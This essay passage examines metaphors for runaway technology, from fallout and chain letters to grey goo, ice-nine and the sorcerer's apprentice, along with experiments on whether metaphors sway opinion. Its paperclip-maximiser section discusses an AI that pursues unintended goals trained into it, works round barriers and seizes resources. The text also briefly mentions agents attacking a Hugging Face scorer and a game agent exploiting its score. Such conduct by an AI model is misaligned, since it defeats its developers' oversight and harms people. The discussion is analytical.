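When controls fail, it matters whether anyone can undo the release. Physical contamination can be very hard to reverse. The main long-lived contaminant around Chernobyl is caesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years, so about 40% of what escaped in 1986 has not yet decayed. It takes 300 years to fall to a thousandth of the original amount. After the Fukushima accident, Japan removed about 14 million cubic metres of soil and still has to find a permanent place for it. But most of the contamination stays where it landed, so people can map it and keep out.

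People have sometimes brought a pathogen back under control after it began to spread. The SARS virus infected about 8,000 people in 2003 and killed nearly 800. Health workers stopped the outbreak within months by isolating patients, who rarely infected anyone before they felt ill. The closely related virus that causes Covid-19 spreads before symptoms appear, and isolation didn't stop it.

A published file can't be recalled, as Joy warned, but it can become less dangerous if people change what it threatens. The code of the Slammer worm still exists, but it can't infect a computer that has Microsoft's patch. A published AI model that is good at finding software flaws likewise becomes less dangerous as companies fix the flaws it can find. These fixes take deliberate work, whereas radioactive caesium becomes less dangerous by itself as it decays.

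A hosted model, which customers use over the internet while its owner keeps the weights, is the easiest of the four to take back.

| What got out | Who can take it back | How long it takes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive contamination | Governments, in part | Decades to centuries | Soil to store and land to avoid |
| Pathogen | Health services, sometimes | Months if they are lucky | Laboratory samples and perhaps animal hosts |
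| Published file | Nobody | No limit | Any copy that someone has kept |
| Hosted model | Its owner | Minutes to days | The weights, and anything users have saved |

Information is harder to recall than contaminated soil once it is published as a file, but easier if it is in a hosted model. Withdrawing a hosted model still leaves users with whatever they saved, which can include something as dangerous as a computer virus the model wrote. Still, a company that isn't sure how dangerous its model is can host it for a few months and publish the weights later, but it can't take the weights back once they are published.

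## Metaphors for uncontrolled transformation

People often picture dangerous technology as something nobody can stop, such as an explosion, a spreading goo or an enchanted broom that keeps fetching water, although a company can withdraw a hosted model within minutes. These images describe different processes. An explosion amplifies itself, goo converts whatever it touches into more goo, and the broom follows an order too literally. The choice of image matters if it affects where people look for danger. Someone who expects an explosion will watch for a sudden event and may miss a process that grows gradually over years.

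### Bombs that explode slowly

An explosion is the usual metaphor for a process that feeds on its own growth, as in Good's "intelligence explosion". The metaphor fits the feedback: each fission in a nuclear bomb causes others, much as each infected computer infects others. But feedback alone doesn't make a process instantaneous or impossible to stop, as the metaphor implies. The Chicago Pile ran on the same kind of chain reaction as a bomb, and its operators stopped it when its power reached half a watt.

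In *The Replication Bomb*, the last chapter of *River Out of Eden* (1995), the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins separates feedback from speed by comparing two kinds of explosion. In a supernova, a star that has burned steadily for billions of years becomes billions of times brighter within a few weeks, then fades. In a replication bomb, something near a star begins to copy itself, and for billions of years an observer elsewhere in the galaxy would notice nothing. The only known replication bomb is life on Earth. It began more than three billion years ago, runs on energy from the sun, and became easy to detect from other stars only when people began broadcasting radio waves.

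A replication bomb starts with copying. Dawkins overstates the growth when he writes that 200 doublings of a single copy would give more copies than there are atoms in the universe. They would give about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, roughly a thousand times the number of atoms in the sun, and matching the usual estimate for the observable universe would take about 266 doublings. He is still right that something must stop the copying long before then.

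Besides copying, Dawkins requires heredity, which he sums up as "like begets like". Burning hydrogen makes more water, but the water inherits nothing, because water molecules don't come in different kinds that each produce their own kind. Louis Pasteur's crystals of tartrate, a salt found in wine, come closer to heredity. They have left-handed and right-handed forms, and each crystal grows by adding molecules of its own form. If the crystals also split in half and grew back, the two forms would compete for material, but nothing more could happen once one form had won.

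The last requirement is therefore variation that never runs out. The antibiotic monensin has 17 places where its structure can be left-handed or right-handed, which allows 2¹⁷, or 131,072, forms, and these would eventually be used up. DNA has no such limit, because it has four letters and no fixed length. A stretch of only 100 letters has 4¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, the same number you get by starting with one and doubling it 200 times.

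Dawkins lists ten thresholds that such an explosion might pass, from the first replicator through many-celled bodies, nerve cells and language to radio and space travel. Nerve cells sped up the process because they let an animal react far faster than its genes can build a body. He admits that one example, life on Earth, is too few to show whether life elsewhere would follow the same course.

His most useful illustration is a chain letter, a postcard that tells its recipient to send six copies to friends within a week or die in agony. If a third of recipients obey, each card leads to two more, so *k* is 2 and the number doubles every week. After 33 weeks there would be more cards than people, and after a year about 4,500 trillion. In practice, people get tired of seeing the same card. Once fewer than one recipient in six obeys, *k* falls below 1 and the letter dies out.

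The wording of a chain letter also changes as people copy it. A polite plea may replace a threat of death, and versions that persuade more people become more common. Dawkins received several versions of a real one, the St Jude letter, and the "A.R.P. officer" in one version had become an "R.A.F. officer" in another. People made these changes, whereas the first replicators changed by chance.

By this standard, the Slammer worm was more like a supernova than life, since it copied itself very quickly but its copies never varied. Openly released AI models are more like chain letters. People download a model, retrain it and share the result, and other people copy the versions they find most useful.

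Someone who pictures an explosion will mostly try to prevent ignition and keep people at a distance. Someone who pictures a replication bomb is more likely to watch for small beginnings, take away what the copies need and expect new variants to get past old defences. The word "bomb" is misleading, though. The only known replication bomb produced every living thing, so copying and variation don't by themselves make something destructive.

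Dawkins also calls life an "information bomb", a phrase that the French theorist Paul Virilio used differently in *La bombe informatique* (1998). Virilio credited Albert Einstein with the idea that there were three bombs, based on atoms, information and population. He argued that every technology brings its own accident, as the ship brought the shipwreck, and that networks connecting everyone instantly would bring an accident that happens everywhere at once.

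The CrowdStrike outage is close to what Virilio described. One company sent the same faulty file to millions of machines, so the file didn't need to copy itself to spread. But more than 99% of Windows computers were unaffected, so "everywhere" exaggerates how uniform real networks are. Virilio's image suggests putting delays and breaks into a network, as stock exchanges do when they halt trading after a steep fall and CrowdStrike now does by releasing updates in stages.

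### Goo and ice

The engineer K. Eric Drexler made the term "grey goo" famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he explained that the self-replicating machines it describes need be neither grey nor gooey. He chose the name to show that something could outcompete all other life and still be less interesting than crabgrass. Most people who repeat the phrase remember the image of sludge but miss his point that winning a competition doesn't make something valuable.

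Drexler told the journal *Nature* in 2004 that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that talk of runaway machines had hampered rational debate about nanotechnology and diverted attention from serious issues such as strategic competition. The fear had spread by 2003, when newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, although he later said he had never used the expression.

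Drexler also published a technical argument, "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in 2004. They accepted that a factory of molecular machines could make the parts for a second factory, so output could double repeatedly. But the machines would stay fixed in place and depend on people for materials, power and instructions, so they could not operate in the wild. Phoenix and Drexler thought such factories would be simpler and more efficient than free-living replicators.

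This argument is a good reason to worry less about an accident, because nobody would need to build the dangerous machine, but it is less reassuring about someone who wants grey goo as a weapon. Phoenix and Drexler wanted governments to ban runaway replicators, which they agreed the laws of physics allow. They were more worried about ordinary weapons made with nanotechnology, which would be easier to build and more attractive to armies.

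Grey goo is a fair picture of a replicator that needs no plan or ill will, but it also assumes that all the copies are alike. Freitas's calculations about heat and materials show how much a real swarm would depend on its surroundings, and Dawkins's account suggests that the swarm might not stay uniform. If the machines sometimes made copying errors that their copies inherited, they would split into competing kinds, and some might feed on the others. A designer could try to prevent such errors, but the machines would then have to consume every kind of living thing without adapting.

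Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* (1963) has a simpler process. Its invented substance, ice-nine, is a form of ice that melts at 45.8°C, and one crystal makes any water it touches freeze in the same form. A scientist thinks of it after a general asks for a way to get marines out of mud. His children keep pieces of it, one piece ends up in the sea, and the oceans freeze. Vonnegut had worked in public relations at General Electric, where the chemist Irving Langmuir had come up with the idea. (Real ice IX exists only at low temperature and high pressure and does nothing of the kind.)

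Something similar does happen on a small scale. In 1998 the HIV drug ritonavir began to crystallise in a form that its maker, Abbott, had never seen and that dissolved too poorly to work properly in capsules. Tiny amounts of the new form could convert fresh batches, and Abbott had to take the capsules off the market until it found another formulation. But the crystals converted only ritonavir, whereas the danger in the novel is worldwide because the substance converts water, which is almost everywhere and mostly connected.

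Vonnegut also left out the heat that water gives off when it freezes. If freezing into ice-nine released as much heat as ordinary freezing, seawater at 15°C would warm to ice-nine's melting point, 46°C, after about a third of it had frozen. The rest could freeze only as fast as the heat escaped. This would slow the freezing, but an ocean at 46°C would still kill nearly everything in it.

The ice-nine metaphor suggests only one safeguard, never making the first crystal. That is sensible for something that spreads by contact alone and cannot be reversed, and it resembles what biologists now recommend for mirror bacteria. The metaphor is a poor guide to technologies that people can patch, cut off from resources or switch off after release.

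### Orders that go wrong

In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and then forgets the word that stops it. He splits the broom with an axe, and both halves go on fetching water until the sorcerer returns. The army of brooms that many people remember comes from Walt Disney's film *Fantasia* (1940).

In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), a couple use a magic paw to wish for £200. The next day they learn that factory machinery has killed their son, and his employer offers them £200 in compensation. The mother insists that the father wish their son alive again. He does, but when something knocks at the door, he uses the last wish to send it away.

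Wiener used both stories in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964) to explain what could go wrong with machines that learn. He wrote that magic is literal-minded and grants what people ask for instead of what they should have asked for. He had raised the same worry in 1960 about machines that learn from war games. Stuart Russell uses the older story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat.

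These stories suggest different safeguards. The apprentice's order was reasonable, but he had no way to cancel it, and his improvised repair doubled the problem. He needed a stop command he had tested beforehand. The couple with the paw needed to know how the money would arrive before they agreed to it. Midas could have tried his wish on one object first. He was luckier than the others, because in Ovid's version the god lets him wash the power away in a river.

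The stories also include elements that may not apply to machines. In Jacobs's story, the wishes go wrong on purpose, because a holy man enchanted the paw to show that people who interfere with fate will regret it. A program that picks a harmful plan has no such intention. Midas's wish is so foolish that readers may conclude that sensible people would be safe, but the owners of a real system can easily choose a measure that looks sensible and fails in a case they didn't think of.

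Literal obedience is also a less accurate picture of AI than it was in Wiener's time. A modern language model asked for help filling a bath will usually respond as if the user doesn't want to flood the house. AI systems now more often follow literally the score that developers use in training or testing. The program that kept hitting the same targets in the boat-racing game maximised its score within the rules, and better-worded requests from users would not have fixed that.

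### The paperclip maximiser

In 2003 Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose highest goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. He chose paperclips because they are harmless and a little silly, so nobody would think the machine was evil. The example is now well known, and there is a computer game about it.

Yudkowsky has complained that most people misread the paperclip maximiser. They imagine that a factory told its AI to make paperclips and the AI took the order too literally, which would make the story another monkey's paw. In the version he prefers, nobody asked for paperclips. The developers tried to give the machine good goals, but training produced one they never intended, which is to make as many as possible of some tiny molecular shape that happens to look like a paperclip. He has suggested calling it a "squiggle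 maximiser" instead.

The distinction matters because better instructions can help if a machine obeys its instructions too literally, but not if training doesn't reliably produce the goals that developers intend. Readers' confusion between the two is understandable, because Bostrom's own book *Superintelligence* (2014) includes a version in which an AI that runs a factory is given the goal of maximising paperclip production.

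A machine clever enough to take over the world would probably realise that nobody wants that many paperclips. Another common objection relies on this, but the machine could know what people want without wanting it too. Bostrom also considers a modest order for exactly a million paperclips. He argues that the machine could never be completely certain it had counted correctly, so it might keep using resources to check.

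The paperclip story correctly illustrates that great harm doesn't require hatred, but its machine has one simple goal that never changes and abilities with no practical limit. Nobody had told the agents that attacked Hugging Face to investigate a scorer, which supports Yudkowsky's reading, but their goals were unstable, unlike the machine's. The story also tends to make people forget about monitoring and limited access, because its machine is already too powerful for either to stop it.

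People also confuse the paperclip maximiser with grey goo because both stories end with the world turned into one kind of thing. However, only the maximiser would look for a way round a barrier.

### Whether a metaphor changes people's minds

The best-known evidence that metaphors affect how people think comes from experiments about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an imaginary city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half read that it was a virus infecting the city, but both versions gave the same statistics.

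When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the students who had read about a beast proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% of those who had read about a virus. The others proposed social reform, such as better schools. Only 3% said the metaphor had influenced them, and most cited the statistics. In a later experiment, changing only the word "beast" to "virus" had almost the same effect.

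The words "beast" and "virus" influenced readers only in certain positions. Giving a synonym for one of them before reading a report that contained neither had no effect. Putting either word at the end of the report also had no effect, which suggests that a metaphor affects how people interpret what comes after it. In Thibodeau and Boroditsky's *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), the metaphor influenced even people who couldn't remember it.

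Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) pointed out in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* that the earlier experiments had no neutral version. They added one that called crime a "problem", and also tested a text without phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which could support either metaphor. In four experiments, one in Dutch and three in English, they found no effect of the metaphor. In the two where they asked people's opinions before and after reading, support for enforcement rose whichever word the report used. Their first three samples were too small to detect a small effect, but the fourth had 1,026 people.

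Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the meaning of one answer option, neighbourhood watch programmes, had changed. Both teams had counted it as enforcement. On a scale from 0 for reform to 100 for enforcement, people had rated it 59 in the earlier research but only 37 in 2014. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform, the expected effect appeared in Steen and colleagues' largest experiment, at about 5 percentage points. They then ran a new experiment without that option.

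| Experiment | Chose enforcement after "beast" | After "virus" |
|---|---|---|
| 2011, several metaphors | 74% | 56% |
| 2011, one word at the start | 71% | 54% |
| 2011, synonym task only | 64% | 65% |
| 2011, one word at the start, choosing what to investigate | 40% | 22% |
| 2011, one word at the end, choosing what to investigate | 31% | 36% |
| 2014, largest experiment, original text and scoring | 52% | 58% |
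| 2015, choice of two policies | 61% | 53% |

Reclassifying an answer after seeing the results is weak support for a finding, even with new ratings to justify it. The new experiment is better evidence, but chance would produce a difference that large about one time in 25. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that metaphors could divide people more than party politics did. In the 2015 experiment, the metaphor moved opinion by 8 points, while Republicans and Democrats differed by 22. The effect is probably real but much smaller than it first seemed.

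People still cite the 2011 result to support strong claims. *The Mirror and the Black Box* (2026), a collection of metaphors for generative AI, cites it to support the view that metaphors have enormous and often unnoticed power over thought and action. It suggests that describing AI systems as, for example, calculators or oracles affects whether people trust them too much or use them too little.

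Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested one version of this idea. They analysed responses from 815 Americans, most of whom had read several pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Some texts used human language, such as saying that models "think and make the decisions they do", while others described the same facts in terms of mechanisms. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about losing control of AI, losing jobs to it, who is responsible for its mistakes, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society.

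The human terms made no substantial difference. A separate group of 97 people did change their opinions after reading articles warning of disaster, so the method could detect a shift. One of these articles compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. But the articles also made claims about danger that were absent from the other texts, so the experiment can't show whether the comparison or the claims changed people's minds. Hou and colleagues also allow that years of exposure to human terms might change opinions even though one reading session didn't.

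Other researchers ask people to supply the metaphors. *From tools to thieves* (2025) does this because people often struggle to describe their views of complicated systems in ordinary surveys. This is a good way to learn which metaphors people use, but not whether the metaphors cause their opinions, since someone who already distrusts AI is more likely to call it a thief. The metaphors also change quickly. The blog Making Science Public (2025) found that most AI metaphors in August 2024, such as the oracle and the digital assistant, stressed wonder and usefulness, and that the metaphors in use had changed by the following year.

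### Fifty-five ways to describe AI

Metaphors may influence laws more than they influence readers' opinions, because judges and officials have to decide which existing category a new technology belongs in. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023) collects 55 analogies for AI and sorts them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what people use it for or what side effects it has. The analogies include a brain, a stochastic parrot, a slave, the new electricity and a societal pollutant.

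Each analogy draws attention to particular remedies. If AI is seen as a product, product safety law seems to cover it, though that law doesn't deal with risks during development. Calling AI a black box highlights how hard it is to explain, but can draw attention away from the people who chose its purpose and data. If AI is seen as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons, the main issue becomes rivalry between states.

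Maas gives examples from several fields. The US military spent years treating the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of war alongside land, sea, air and space, and this supported the creation of US Cyber Command. Early debates about nanotechnology relied on comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified crops. In lawsuits over AI image generators, artists have called the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of their work, while defenders compare them to an art inspector who measures pictures without keeping them.

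The lawsuits also show why it is hard to tell how much a metaphor influences people's views. Both sides chose the comparison that would help them win, so the metaphors may reflect their interests more than they shape their views. Maas notes that even people who read about crime described as a virus mostly preferred enforcement, and he doesn't think there is one correct metaphor for AI. He recommends asking what an analogy hides, what other analogy would fit the same feature and which laws or institutions each one favours.

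### A test for a metaphor

Anyone who uses a metaphor of runaway change should be able to name the variable that grows, the limit that stops it and a point at which someone could intervene.

| Image | What grows | What stops it | Where someone could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain letter | Cards in circulation | Recipients who have seen it before | Any recipient can throw it away |
| Grey goo | Total mass of the machines | Materials, energy and waste heat | Before anyone builds a free-living replicator |
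| Ice-nine | Amount of frozen water | Heat, then a shortage of water | Before anyone makes a crystal |
| Sorcerer's broom | Water in the house | The right word | When giving the order, by testing the word first |
| Paperclip maximiser | Resources the machine controls | Nothing that the story mentions | During training, or while people can still limit its access |
| Intelligence explosion | Speed of AI research | Hardware, slow experiments or harder problems | Before using each new model to build the next |

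Goethe's story of the broom is useful for an argument about off switches, but it is a poor metaphor for explosive growth. A broom that brings 10 litres of water a minute brings 600 in an hour, and splitting it in two raises this to 1,200. If the number of brooms doubled every minute instead, after an hour they would be carrying almost 1% of the world's oceans each minute.

Bostrom gave the paperclip maximiser no limit because he wanted to show what an unlimited machine would do with a silly goal. Someone who uses it to predict the future has to get the limit from elsewhere, such as evidence about hardware or about how well people can detect and stop such a system. The intelligence explosion has several possible limits, and people disagree about which one would apply first and how soon.

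The monkey's paw isn't in the table because nothing in the story grows. It's still a good warning that getting what you asked for can bring harm you didn't expect, even from a system that never copies or improves itself.
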